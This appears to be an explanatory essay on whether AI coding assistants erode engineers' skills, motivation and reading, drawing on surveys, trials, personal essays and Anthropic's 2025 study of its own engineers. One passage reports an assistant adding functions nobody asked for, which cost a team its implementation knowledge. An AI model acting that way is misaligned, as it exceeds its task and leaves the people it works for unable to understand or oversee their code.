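# Whether AI coding assistants erode engineers' skill, motivation and reading

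## The question and the kinds of evidence that bear on it

An AI coding assistant is a tool that writes, explains or repairs code for a software engineer. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text and source code to continue whatever text it receives. The engineer can start a line of code for the assistant to finish, or type a request in ordinary English. Many engineers who work this way say they feel their skills slipping, have less desire to study, and have stopped reading documentation and books. It is hard to establish whether they are right, partly because the tools have changed so much in five years.

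### From line completion to agents

Code editors completed programmers' words long before language models existed. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) begins its history in 1996 with IntelliSense, a feature of Visual Basic that looked up which names could come next but could not compose anything new. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, opened a technical preview of Copilot on June 29, 2021, and released it generally a year later. Copilot ran on Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained on 159 gigabytes of Python code. It could compose new code, and it suggested the next line or the next few inside the editor, which the engineer could accept or ignore.

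After OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, engineers could paste in an error message and ask what it meant instead of searching the web or reading a manual. From 2023, editors such as Cursor put the chat next to the code and let the assistant change files directly.

A coding agent carries out many steps by itself between human instructions. It reads the project, edits files, runs the tests, and tries again when something fails. Farrag (2026), in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, dates this generation of tools to 2025, while Michels and colleagues date the start of the shift to agents to 2024. In February 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for the extreme form of this practice, in which the engineer checks that the program runs but does not read the code.

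Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. Its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44% of respondents used AI tools in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Agents spread later and faster. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) puts daily use of them at work at 14% in the 2025 survey and 37% in a separate poll in April 2026. Results from a 2022 study, in which people accepted or refused a few lines of code at a time, may therefore not apply to an engineer who now gives an agent an afternoon's work.

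### Three claims, and three meanings of losing a skill

Imagine an engineer, Marit, who has written server software for nine years. Her employer gave everyone a coding agent at the start of 2025. She says she is getting worse, no longer feels like studying, and has not opened a manual in months.

The claim about skill concerns how well an engineer does a task without the assistant. The claim about motivation concerns her wish to learn and her persistence, which experimenters usually measure by counting how often people skip a hard problem. The claim about reading concerns her use of documentation, question sites and books. Any of these claims could hold without the others. An engineer might read no documentation for a year and lose nothing, if the assistant gives her the same content when she asks. She might also keep all her skills and still find the thought of reading a new technical book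 unbearable.

"Losing skill" needs to be split further into three cases. The first is skill atrophy, the loss through disuse of an ability someone already had. Marit used to hunt down memory leaks by hand, but the agent has done it since 2025, and she fumbled when she tried again last month. The second is a failure of skill formation, in which someone never acquires the ability. Last year Marit's team moved to Rust, a programming language she did not know, and she has shipped several services in it with the agent's help but could not write one alone. The third is obsolescence, in which the skill is no longer needed. Marit has forgotten the option letters of a dozen command-line tools, which she once knew by heart and will probably never need again.

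Atrophy, failure to form a skill, and obsolescence require different evidence. Showing that Marit's skill has atrophied requires an earlier score of hers. Showing that a skill failed to form requires a comparison with someone like her who learned Rust without an agent. No test of Marit can show that a skill is obsolete, because that depends on how often the agent fails or is unavailable in her work, and on whether she needs the skill to judge what it produces. People who agree about what Marit can and cannot do may therefore still disagree about whether hunting memory leaks is now as obsolete as the option letters.

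The literature is inconsistent in its terms for losing a skill and never forming one. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, uses "de-skilling" only for the atrophy of a skill the learner once had. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, uses "erosion" for skill that never forms and expressly excludes decay. Journalism tends to merge the two meanings. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, discusses a study of experienced endoscopists alongside a trial of programmers working on a task they had to learn, though only the doctors already had the tested skill.

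### How the loss is supposed to happen

*Agents That Teach* (Mehra, Suri and colleagues, 2026) offers a full version of the causal story for programmers. The researchers work at the consultancy Accenture and want to build a tool that teaches engineers while an agent works. They argue for the story by analogy and from other people's studies, but did not test it as a whole.

Suppose Marit's payment service fails at random under load. Before 2025 she would have searched for the error message, read explanations until one fit, and tried a repair that made things worse before writing one that worked. Now she pastes the error into the agent and has a fix within a minute. Handing over mental work in this way is called cognitive offloading, and it leaves her with less practice. She also doesn't see the agent's failed attempts, so she encounters and solves fewer errors. She misses out on incidental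 learning too, such as how database connections work, which she would once have picked up while trying to stop the failures. The next time the agent is unavailable, she does worse than she otherwise would have. This makes the agent more appealing, so she hands over more work. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) calls the eventual result a "hollow orchestrator", an engineer who still holds the job and signs off on changes but no longer understands them.

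A little arithmetic makes the story more exact. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model people whose job is to catch errors that an automated checker might miss. Their accounting for skill fits Marit too:

next period's skill = q × present skill + what practice and training add

Here q is the share of a skill that survives a period without practice. In this invented example, q is 0.9 per half-year and ordinary work adds 10 points. Marit's skill of 100 then stays at 100, because she loses 10 points each half-year and regains them. If the agent halves her practice, so that work adds only 5 points, her skill falls to about 80 after five half-years and drifts towards 50. In Rust she starts from zero, and over the same time she reaches about 20 instead of the 41 she would reach with full practice. The same cut in practice causes atrophy in the old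 skill and poor formation in the new one. If weaker skill also leads her to offload more work, her practice shrinks further and her skill ends up below 50.

Each link in this argument could fail. Some skills may barely fade, which would put q close to 1. The agent may free hours that Marit spends on harder design problems, so that practice shifts from one skill to another without shrinking in total. Reading the agent's explanation may itself be practice. Yao builds this last possibility into a formal model in which skill depends on the learner's effort and her use of AI. The model assumes that AI adds no skill without effort, and that more AI increases the skill gained from any effort she does make. If both assumptions hold, AI harms skill only by displacing effort, and an engineer who still works through the problem with an assistant ends up better than one who has no assistant. Much of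 the dispute is about whether engineers keep making that effort when they can simply request a finished answer, which connects the claim about skill to the claim about motivation.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Most research on coding assistants concerns productivity. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) groups this research into studies of what developers report, how they perform on controlled tasks, and what they ship. Shipped code is plentiful, but it is poor evidence of developers' skill because it includes the assistant's work. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, told Lenharo that people can perform well because they are "basically borrowing skills from the AI".

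Marit is about the best source on her own motivation, since nobody else knows whether she still wants to open a book. She is a less reliable source on her skill, because her sense of being rusty may come from one bad afternoon and she can't know how skilled she would be if she had never used the agent. Michels and colleagues list a gap between self-report and independent measurement as a recurring pattern in productivity research, and there is no obvious reason why people should judge their own decline more accurately than their own speed.

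A survey puts the same questions to many people, so it can show whether Marit is unusual. But it still relies on self-report, and the people who answer may not be representative. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026) had 48 people rate 26 activities and experiences, such as stepping through code with a debugger, once for work with AI and once for work without it. The paper acknowledges that the ratings are partly retrospective, so some of them rely on memory. The Stack Overflow survey is far larger, with more than 30,000 respondents according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). But Our World in Data, a statistics site, warns that the respondents are not a random sample, because frequent users of Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey. This bias matters for the claim about reading, because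 the survey is most likely to miss engineers who have given up on question sites.

In a randomized trial, participants are assigned at random to work with or without the assistant. With enough people, the two groups start out much alike, so a later difference in scores comes from the assistant or from luck, and statistics can estimate how much luck could explain. But a trial usually lasts a single session, far too short for a nine-year-old skill to decay, so trials bear mainly on skill formation. In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), for example, 52 developers worked with an unfamiliar code library. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that poorer results just after such a session do not by themselves establish durable loss. Also, the experimenter typically assigns only access to the assistant, and participants decide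 how to use it. Those who choose delegation, having the assistant produce the whole solution, may differ even before the trial from those who ask it for explanations.

Trials often give the size of a difference as Cohen's d. Suppose two groups take a debugging test without AI. Engineers who had trained without an assistant average 70 points, and engineers who had trained with one average 62. Whether eight points is a lot depends on how much individuals vary anyway. Cohen's d divides the gap between the averages by the spread of individual scores, which statisticians measure as the standard deviation. With a spread of 16 points:

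d = (70 − 62) / 16 = 0.5

With a spread of 40, the same eight points would give 0.2, and with a spread of 10 they would give 0.8. By convention, researchers call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Even when d is 0.5, about 31% of the lower group score above the higher group's average, assuming scores follow a bell curve. The value of d also doesn't show whether a difference is due to chance, and two groups of five people can easily differ by 0.5 through chance alone.

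Market and traffic data, such as visits to a question site or sales of programming books, record what people did on a larger scale than any survey. They are the natural evidence for the claim about reading, but they do not identify who left or why. A fall in visits could mean that engineers read less, that they read the same material through an assistant, or that the site had been declining for years. Release dates help a little, since an analyst can check whether the trend changed after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022 or was already downward.

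Before-and-after studies come closest to measuring atrophy. Researchers measure how well people do a task unaided, then measure it again once a tool has become routine, as in the study of endoscopists. Gan and Gan point out that such a comparison can document a decline but cannot separate lost skill from changes in effort, case difficulty, or general conditions. Adding a comparison group reduces this uncertainty. If Marit's team scores 10 points lower after two years with the agent, and a similar team without one scores 6 points lower over the same period, only the 4-point difference might be due to the agent.

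### The study that would settle the matter

The best design would avoid these weaknesses by testing the same engineers, always without AI, before they got the assistant and then repeatedly over several years, with a comparison group tested on the same schedule. Each test would use new tasks, so that nobody improves by remembering the answers. The tests would cover skills the engineers already had, to measure atrophy, and skills they were meant to learn during that time, to measure skill formation.

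Gan and Gan design a version of this study for teams that check work for errors. Every team eventually gets the tool, but in random order, so at any moment some teams have had it for a long time and others not at all. The researchers measure expertise beforehand, record how much practice people actually get, and test them without the tool. They also randomly assign some people, separately, to extra training. If the training prevents the decline in skill, lost practice is the likely cause. The tests would have to be large, because in the worked example a test with 100 faulty and 100 clean cases has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of about 0.8, while one period's loss of skill is 0.37 on the same scale.

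In 2025, 79% of Stack Overflow's survey respondents already used AI tools, so an employer would struggle to find engineers it could test before they first used an assistant. Engineers who still refuse to use one are unlikely to resemble the rest. A company could still stagger the rollout of each new generation of agents, but this would measure the effect of moving from one assistant to a stronger one.

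As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a study that follows the same programmers over time, compares them with programmers who don't use assistants, and tests what both groups can do unaided. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed the same 95 professionals in October 2024 and again in April 2025, but all of them already used assistants, and the reported questions concern perceptions. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues, 2026) analyzed two years of logs from the code editors of 800 developers. These logs record activity but don't show what a developer could do alone. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) compares 669 developers, before and after agents entered their work, with 228 controls from projects without agents, but it measures working habits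 such as testing and code review.

Yao's study comes closest. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. It also links some of them to the finals of two international contests that prohibit AI and are supervised in person, so it has a record of how those finalists perform without assistance. But Yao cannot observe who used AI. He infers it from signs in the practice records, such as more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick retries, and a programmer who was improving without AI might show the same signs. The subjects are also contestants whose skill is still growing, so the study cannot show whether an engineer nine years into her career is losing skill she already had.

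## What engineers report about themselves

No long-running test of experienced engineers is available, so the evidence for skill atrophy comes mostly from what engineers say about themselves. A few have described their own decline in enough detail to show which abilities they think they have lost.

### Accounts of loss

Jarett Malouf has been coding for more than ten years and works at a large technology company. In *Stack Underflow*, an essay for the magazine The New Atlantis, Malouf (2026) says he does a good part of his job by pasting things into an AI agent, which does the thinking and the work. When a colleague sends him a technical question beyond him, he pastes in the conversation. In meetings, he sometimes types a question to the agent as someone asks it, so he can answer without pausing. He himself mostly just rewords the agent's answers to sound human.

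Shortly before writing the essay, he took a coding test, partly for fun and partly to see whether he still could. He got stuck almost immediately. The problem was simple and he could have taught someone the solution, but writing it out "felt like coding on a typewriter", and he gave up. He found he could no longer build a tree in the programming language Java. A tree stores data in branches, and computer science students usually learn to build one early.

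If Malouf is right about himself, he still knows the concepts but has lost his fluency. But the test didn't represent his job well. Java's standard library already contains trees, and working engineers seldom wrote their own even before AI. Malouf describes such exercises as tests that junior candidates had to pass to get into companies like Facebook or Google. He may have last built a tree when he was looking for work, so he might have struggled in 2019 too. He also stopped early, so it's unclear whether an hour of practice would have brought the skill back.

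Addy Osmani worries more about losing judgement than about losing the ability to type code. He works on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, after more than 14 years at Google, and often runs several agents at once. "Nothing in my day-to-day forces critical thinking on me", he wrote in an essay on X. He expects unused skills to go "probably faster than you might guess". TechRadar's *'Skills you stop exercising are going to go away'* reported his comments in November 2026. Other Anthropic engineers had voiced similar fears in interviews in 2025.

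Osmani finds that better models make it harder to stay alert, because obvious errors have become rare. According to *Anthropic工程师警告：AI越强，人类越容易陷入“认知投降”* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), he describes a decline in which someone reads the agent's first report carefully, skims the second, and checks only the outline of the third. At first, people offload work but still take responsibility for the result. Later they build on the agent's output without testing it. Eventually they mistake the output for their own opinion and no longer see anything to check. Osmani calls this last stage "cognitive surrender", a term he takes from the Wharton School researchers Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave.

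He has not given up agents. InternetUA's *ШІ краде здатність думати самостійно* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same essay, lists his advice, which is to form a hypothesis before prompting, ask the agent what it could not verify, and hand over completely only tasks where mistakes do little harm. He would also keep doing by hand the work an engineer most needs to remember how to do. The warning is slightly more credible because it hardly helps a company that sells a coding agent commercially. But lost alertness is harder to demonstrate than a failure to build a tree, because an engineer's failure to check has no visible consequence when the agent is right.

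Reports from people early in their careers are harder to interpret. Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, interviewed 20 software professionals in Bangladesh in September 2026. One, a developer with one to two years of experience, said "my level of human thinking has dropped a lot" and admitted to sometimes submitting AI-written code without adequate review. This developer started work in about 2024 or 2025, when assistants were already common, so they have probably done little professional work without one. They may be describing a skill that stopped growing, even though "dropped" suggests atrophy.

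Another interviewee, with three to five years of experience, said they used to start on a problem by thinking about how to solve it, but now think first about how to explain it to the AI. The same developer had generated about 65,000 lines of code in five days and, after two weeks of reviewing them, still hadn't opened some of the files.

### Gains, and losses of another kind

The most detailed account of a gain also comes from Osmani (2026). In *Agentic Skill Decay*, he describes learning complex 3D graphics programming, in which he is no expert, with an agent. He asks it to explain the concept it has just implemented and how the parts connect. He had learned JavaScript, C++ and the tuning of graphics-heavy programs by trying a guess, often a very wrong one. When it failed, he consulted Stack Overflow, the documentation or, for obscure topics, books, and then tried again. He credits most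 of his present judgement to thousands of these small repetitions, and he thinks agents now let people skip many of them.

Osmani attributes the difference to wanting to learn. He says most people ask for a scheduling app without adding "and teach me how to do it", either because that doesn't occur to them or because they feel pressure to ship. He adds that engineers learn little from a task that goes right the first time, since they have no failure to investigate. His account fits Yao's model, in which AI does harm only by displacing effort. But Osmani has decades of practice at learning to program, and he warns that for an engineer three years into a career, "plausible code may arrive faster than your ability to judge it".

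Several of the Bangladeshi interviewees say they guard against this. One, with more than ten years of experience, researches an unfamiliar technology and builds a small trial project before involving the AI, but gives it more freedom on simple applications. Three others began by delegating unfamiliar tasks outright and later switched to learning about them first. Of the 20 interviewees, 19 said they develop some understanding before they delegate unfamiliar work. Fifteen do so by asking the AI for explanations, and six consult documentation or other references. This is reassuring, but it is also what a conscientious professional would want to tell an interviewer. One developer who built a project in an unfamiliar technology could check that it behaved correctly but could not check the code.

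The Pragmatic Engineer's *The grief when AI writes most of the code*, a post on a software engineering blog, describes a grief that an engineer could feel without losing any skill. The writer expects AI to write most of his code from now on. He says it already works faster than he does, with similar results, and does better in languages he knows less well. He remembers how daunting his first real programming class was, and the years of practice, books and blogs it took to become good. It feels to him as if something valuable is being taken away. A survey respondent with the same feeling might well report it as a loss of skill.

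Engineers can also lose knowledge of a particular program without losing general skill. When Jahan and colleagues asked interviewees about changing AI-generated code later, 16 of the 20 reported difficulty recovering the reasons behind it. A respondent to their survey wrote that after an assistant added functions nobody had asked for, "we lost the implementation knowledge". Even an excellent engineer would have the same difficulty with code that nobody on the team had written or studied. The remedy would be better records and closer review, and retraining the engineer would not help much.

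Whether such losses matter depends on how often an engineer still needs to understand the code. In *Coding is NOT solved*, Ewerlöf (2026), who has spent four years building with AI and building AI systems, allows three cases in which nobody needs to read the code: a proof of concept, software for personal use, and a cyberattack, where the risk falls on someone else. In all other cases, he argues, engineers cannot offload their understanding, because they need it to take responsibility for what they run. Malouf asks, without answering, whether AI will improve fast enough at writing and debugging code to make up for what engineers forget. If it does, what he forgot about the tree matters no more than the option letters Marit forgot.

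### What developers write about one another

Essayists are a self-selected group, and editors narrow it further. To study ordinary conversation, Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, collected 1,154 posts from three programming forums on Reddit and from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. They searched in late September 2025 for the exact phrase "ai slop", which means low-quality AI output, usually produced in bulk. They used Claude Code to label the posts by theme, and one of the three researchers then checked every label and changed 234.

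One of the researchers' 15 themes is skill atrophy, which they define as "Declining developer capability over time due to AI reliance". They describe these posts as accounts of "collective deskilling", but the commenters they quote don't report a decline in their own skills. One complains that many others in the field let AI do their job and "slowly let their brains rot away". Another describes a Catch-22 in which only experienced engineers can use AI well, but people become experienced by working without it, so it is unclear where new experienced engineers will come from. This worry is about how people who may not have started work yet will develop skills. A third commenter, whom the researchers quote on the labour market, is happily keeping their own skills sharp and expects to charge well for cleaning up the mess.

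Skill atrophy did not dominate the discussion either, although the search had selected people who were already complaining about AI. Of the 978 posts that received any label, 256 concerned the incentives that produce slop. Skill atrophy was not among the four most common labels, the fourth of which applied to 155 posts, so it came up in at most 16% of the labelled posts.

Baltes and colleagues do not claim that these frequencies hold for developers in general, and they note that the search missed neutral and positive accounts, as well as critics who avoid the word "slop". They also excluded one thread about using AI successfully that did not treat slop as a problem. The study is therefore good evidence that developers worry about deskilling in their profession, but it provides very little evidence of how many have noticed it in themselves. It describes the situation in September 2025, before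 daily use of agents had become common.

### What 137 practitioners ticked

Jahan and colleagues asked a larger group more direct questions. Before the interviews, in June 2026, they surveyed 137 software professionals working in Bangladesh, recruited through LinkedIn, Facebook, Discord and personal contacts. All 137 used AI for software development, and 93.4% used it several times a day. The most common experience level was three to five years, and only 12 people had more than ten.

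The survey was about technical debt, meaning shortcuts in software that make later changes costlier, and skill came up under the heading of "people debt". Respondents rated this statement:

"AI-assisted development may negatively affect collaboration, learning, or developer skill growth."

Of the respondents, 73.0% agreed or strongly agreed, 21.2% were neutral and 5.8% disagreed. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the statement is only that AI "may" have these effects, and someone who worries about collaboration alone can agree with it. The part about skill refers to growth, so it barely covers the loss of existing skills.

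The next question was more concrete:

"Which people-related challenges have you experienced due to AI-generated code?"

Respondents could tick as many items as they liked from a list, choose "None", or write in their own. The five most common answers were:

| Challenge | Share of 137 respondents |
|---|---|
| Over-dependence on AI tools | 73.7% |
| Reduced understanding of generated code | 64.2% |
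| Skill degradation / problem-solving reduction | 64.2% |
| Reduced collaboration among team members | 59.9% |
| Communication gaps during development | 48.9% |

Jahan and colleagues call over-dependence and skill degradation "risks" in one passage, although the question was about what people have experienced. The question didn't specify whose skill had degraded, so a developer could truthfully tick the box after seeing colleagues' skills decline, even if their own had not. In answer to another question, one respondent described declining hands-on problem-solving among team members who relied more and more on AI.

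The numbers also depend heavily on how the survey asked the question. When given a list of options, 101 of the 137 respondents selected over-dependence. Only 16 of the 109 usable answers (15%) concerned overreliance when the survey asked people to describe, in their own words, a situation in which AI had caused problems in a project. That figure probably understates how many people have this concern, because the questions differ and someone describing one incident will leave out other problems. But a list makes it easy to endorse a worry one might not have raised, and Jahan and colleagues note that the options may have influenced what people selected.

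Most of the same people also said that AI had taught them something. Asked whether AI tools had helped them learn new concepts or technologies, 64.2% answered "significantly", 32.1% "somewhat", and nobody "never". By coincidence, the share who reported significant learning equals the share who ticked skill degradation, which is 88 people in each case. Since there were only 137 respondents, the two groups must overlap:

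88 + 88 − 137 = 39

At least 39 people, more than a quarter of the sample, both named skill degradation as a challenge and said that AI had significantly helped them learn. These can both be true, since someone can get worse at writing a sorting routine by hand while learning a new database. Osmani describes a similar mixture. So the 64.2% figure for skill degradation does not measure how many people think AI has made them worse engineers overall.

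Jahan and colleagues warn that the answers "do not establish measurable changes in developer ability". They did not test anyone, and their recruitment may have attracted people with strong opinions or more experience with AI assistants.

### How self-reports mislead

Public accounts probably make loss look more common than it is, because people who feel a loss have more to write about than someone who tried a coding test and passed it. Warnings also attract readers. Ewerlöf reports that his essay reached second place on Hacker News and drew 473 points and 476 comments within days, with a reception he found unusually favourable for the site. There is also some pressure to stay quiet, because an engineer who admits to being unable to code without help may be risking a job.

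Engineers who are right that their skills have declined may still be wrong about the cause. Suppose Marit's employer had made her a team leader in the same month that it introduced the coding agent. She would now spend her days on plans, reviews and meetings, and would be rusty at finding memory leaks with or without the agent. Engineers with a decade of experience often take on such duties, and many who moved into management before 2021 found that their coding had slipped. Running agents is also a change of role, which Malouf describes by comparing today's engineer to a commandant who no longer lays the bricks, and this makes the two causes even harder to separate.

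Age and weariness also make these reports harder to interpret. Baltes and colleagues quote a Hacker News commenter who is "almost 40", used to love technology and is coming to loathe it. The commenter blames AI slop, but other people have tired of the same work at about that age for other reasons.

Engineers may also lose skill without noticing. Malouf maintained complicated software every working day, and by his account he learned that something was missing only when he took a test without his agent. An engineer who reports no loss may not have tried working without an assistant lately.

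Some experimental evidence suggests that AI help distorts confidence. *Cognitive Surrender* (Osmani, 2026) summarizes three experiments in which Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people access to an AI set up to be wrong half the time. Participants accepted its wrong answers 73% of the time, and having access to it made them more confident. Osmani thinks they borrowed their confidence from the model. These experiments concerned reasoning in general, and they measured confidence in particular answers rather than people's opinion of their own skill after months of use. They make it plausible that heavy users overrate themselves but do not show that engineers do.

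Self-selection inflates the number of published complaints, and unnoticed decline makes positive reports less informative. No one knows the size of either effect, so we can't assume they cancel out. Specific claims deserve more trust than general ones, because a statement like "I could not build a tree in Java last week" describes an event, while engineers who choose "skill degradation" from a list of options may mean different things by it.

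A specific claim can also be checked against an earlier result, if one exists. Engineers at large companies often had to pass a coding test to get hired, and an employer that kept the scores could give volunteers a similar test now, without AI. But candidates commonly practise for weeks before these tests, so nearly everyone would do worse on a surprise retest. To isolate the effect of the assistant, the employer would have to give volunteers time to prepare again, and compare heavy users of AI assistants with colleagues hired in the same year who seldom use them.

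## Anthropic's study of its own engineers, 2025

No employer appears to have published a retest of that kind. The fullest account from inside a single company comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models and sells Claude Code. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) describes what the company's engineers and researchers said about working with these tools. Nobody tested what the participants could do unaided. The interviews are useful mainly because engineers who were practising less disagreed about whether this was a serious problem and gave their reasons.

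### Who took part

In August 2025, a team led by Saffron Huang surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them at length. It also ran an automated analysis of 200,000 Claude Code transcripts from February and August of that year. The best models available then were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which newer models have since far surpassed.

Of the 132 respondents, 68 answered posts on Slack, the company's internal chat system. The researchers also messaged 207 people on 20 teams directly, and the other 64 respondents came from this group, a response rate of less than a third. For the interviews, the researchers took the first 53 people to reply. Anthropic acknowledges that staff who were especially engaged with Claude, or had strong opinions about it either way, may have been more likely to take part.

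Respondents also had to give their names in the first item of Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*. They were telling their employer what they thought of a product it sells, and Anthropic acknowledges that this may have inflated their praise. That makes their admissions of decline a little more believable, although an engineer who says Claude is so good that they no longer practise is also praising the product.

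The survey has no question about losing skill, so all the evidence on that subject comes from the interviews, for which Anthropic gives hardly any counts. Anthropic reports that "some" engineers worried about atrophy, but not how many. The researchers asked respondents for their years of experience, but the published results do not compare beginners with veterans. Such a comparison might have helped to distinguish engineers losing skills from engineers never developing them.

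### A year of growing use

On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it made them 50% more productive, up from 20%. They gave the earlier figures from memory. The answer options were mostly bands 20 points wide, so someone whose use had risen from 39% to 41% would have moved up a whole band. Anthropic cites research by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which experienced developers working on familiar code overestimated how much AI helped them. The company's code records are firmer evidence of a change in output. When its engineers adopted Claude Code, they completed 67% more code changes per person per day.

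Despite this heavy use, more than half of the respondents said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work, the lowest option on the form. Some may have taken the phrase to mean work that needs no checking, and others work that needs only a light check. Either way, these engineers were still steering, reading and correcting most of the work that involved Claude, so they were getting some kind of practice.

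The session transcripts show how quickly the division of work was changing:

| Claude Code sessions at Anthropic | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest run of actions without human input (average) | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Human messages per session (average) | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Task complexity on a five-point scale (average) | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Share of sessions that built new features | 14.3% | 36.9% |
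| Share of sessions on code design or planning | 1.0% | 9.9% |

Interviewees consistently said they kept high-level thinking and design for themselves, yet design and planning grew faster than any other use in the table. Many called the boundary a "moving target" and said they adjusted it as the models improved.

One engineer compared this growth in trust to their use of Google Maps. At first they used it only for routes they did not know, much as they asked Claude to write SQL, a database language they did not know, but wrote Python themselves. Then they used it for routes they knew except for the last mile. Now they use it "even for my daily commute" and take whatever detour it suggests, and they use Claude Code in a similar way.

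In this account, the engineer first delegated work in which they had little skill to lose, and eventually delegated the work they knew best. A driver who follows the app to work still knows the way, at least for now, but has stopped practising it. The comparison understates the risk of mistakes, because a driver notices a bad detour and loses a few minutes, whereas a fault in a program may go unnoticed until heavy use or an attacker exposes it. Google Maps also has traffic information that the driver lacks, but Claude may have less information than the engineer. Another interviewee often did a task by hand because Claude lacked their knowledge of how the team's code worked.

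### Wider range, less practice in depth

Many interviewees said Claude let them do a wider range of work. Engineers who normally wrote server software were building user interfaces, and researchers were making their own visualizations. One engineer built an interface that surprised the company's designers and told them, "Claude did this - I just prompted it."

That engineer could do more with Claude but may not have become better at building interfaces alone. Another interviewee said Claude made up for their lack of experience with Git, which tracks versions of code, and Linux, an operating system on which much server software runs. Others did report learning. One said they learned faster in some areas because they could test ideas quickly. Another was delighted by how fast they could now learn things "or even just be effective without fully learning things". The difference between those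 two outcomes matters a lot for someone who later has to work without the assistant.

One engineer said that people who debug a hard problem themselves read documentation and code that turn out to be irrelevant to the fault, but this reading helps them build a mental model of how the system works. Claude goes straight to the fault, so engineers who use it do much less of this learning. Even an assistant that answers every question correctly could therefore leave engineers knowing less about the system.

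Another interviewee used to explore every configuration option of a new tool, and now asks the AI how to use it. This engineer could once recall details instantly in conversations with teammates, and notices the difference now. Someone else worried that Claude may disrupt how people learn by letting them skip the easy case of a problem, which they usually solve before struggling with a harder one.

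Most of these are failures to form new skills, since the engineers are talking about tools and systems they don't yet understand. Anthropic later ran a randomized trial on this kind of learning. Clear reports of atrophy are rarer. One engineer said "I am for sure atrophying in my skills as a software engineer". Another said they had lost only less important skills, such as making charts, and could still write critical code very well. A senior engineer, who mostly used AI when they already knew roughly what the answer should be, said they would worry more if they were earlier in their career. They had learned to recognize good answers by doing the work "the hard way". A few engineers sometimes solved a problem by hand to maintain their skills, even when they knew Claude could do it.

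### Enjoyment and colleagues

Engineers also disagreed about whether they missed writing code. One, who had been programming for 25 years, felt that an era was ending and that feeling competent at programming was a core part of their job satisfaction. Another said that a day of prompting was much less fun than putting on some music and building something alone. But a third had expected to feel scared or bored by now and was excited instead, because they had discovered that they "just enjoy what I get out of writing code". Someone else missed the calm concentration of reorganizing code but would gladly give it up to get so much more done.

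Respondents estimated that 44% of their Claude-assisted work was work they would not have enjoyed doing themselves. Anthropic reports this figure next to interview comments about delegating boring work. But the survey question distinguished only between work people would have enjoyed and work they would not have, so the answers imply that respondents would have enjoyed the other 56%.

These comments bear only partly on the claim about motivation, because an engineer can miss writing code and still want to study. A few interviewees even said Claude had made them more persistent. One now keeps going with tasks they "would've given up on immediately", and others procrastinated less because starting took less energy. But they were describing work with Claude, and may be no more persistent than before when they work without it.

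Engineers now often go to Claude first with questions they once asked colleagues. One employee asked far more questions than before but sent 80–90% of them to Claude. Another said Claude let them rely on their team 80% less, but they still went to colleagues for the remaining 20%, which they called crucial. About half of interviewees said their collaboration with colleagues had not changed. Some of the others liked not having to take up a colleague's time, and one disliked how often people responded to their questions by asking whether they had tried Claude.

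A senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues asked questions less often, but added that they now got better answers and learned faster. The engineer can judge the drop in questions better than the learning, because juniors' questions are one of the best ways to find out what they don't understand. An opinion piece in the Deseret News (2025) cited the same remark and warned that junior engineers risk losing a supervised apprenticeship in skills they will need in senior roles.

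### The supervision paradox

Whether less practice matters depends largely on what Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision", which is that checking an assistant's code takes the same skills that using the assistant may weaken. One interviewee worried much less about losing the ability to do tasks independently than about losing the ability "to safely use AI for the tasks that I care about". Constant access to AI would not address this worry, because it is about working with the AI safely.

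A security engineer, for example, described one of Claude's solutions as "really smart in the dangerous way", like an idea from a gifted beginner. Only someone with experience would have recognized the problem.

The argument holds only if an agent's work needs a human check, a good check draws on skill at writing code, and using agents weakens that skill. The second condition is easy to doubt, because reviewing code may be a separate skill that heavy users of agents practise more than before. One interviewee said that at least 70% of their work had become reviewing and revising code. But reviewers also need to know how a plausible design can go wrong, and many engineers learn this by building such designs and seeing them fail.

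Better agents make the paradox less serious, but how much less depends on how much code they produce. Suppose Marit's agent makes 100 changes a month, 10% of them contain a serious fault, and she misses 20% of those faults, or two a month. A later agent puts faults in only 2% of its changes but makes 500 changes a month. Marit is now out of practice and misses half of the faults, or five a month.

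faults that get through = changes × fault rate × share missed

before: 100 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 2

after: 500 × 0.02 × 0.50 = 5

The new agent is five times as reliable, yet more faults get through. If Marit had kept her skill, the number would have stayed at two. For her to lose that skill without more faults getting through, the agent's reliability would have to improve enough to offset both the growth in its output and the decline in her checking.

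### The argument from abstraction

Other interviewees thought these skills were becoming unnecessary, as many programming skills had before, and saw English as the next programming language. Early programmers set physical switches or wrote assembly language, which spells out a processor's instructions one at a time. Compilers now produce those instructions from more readable languages, so most engineers today have never done this work. One interviewee was glad to have learned to build linked lists, a basic way of storing data that modern languages provide ready-made, but didn't mind no longer building them.

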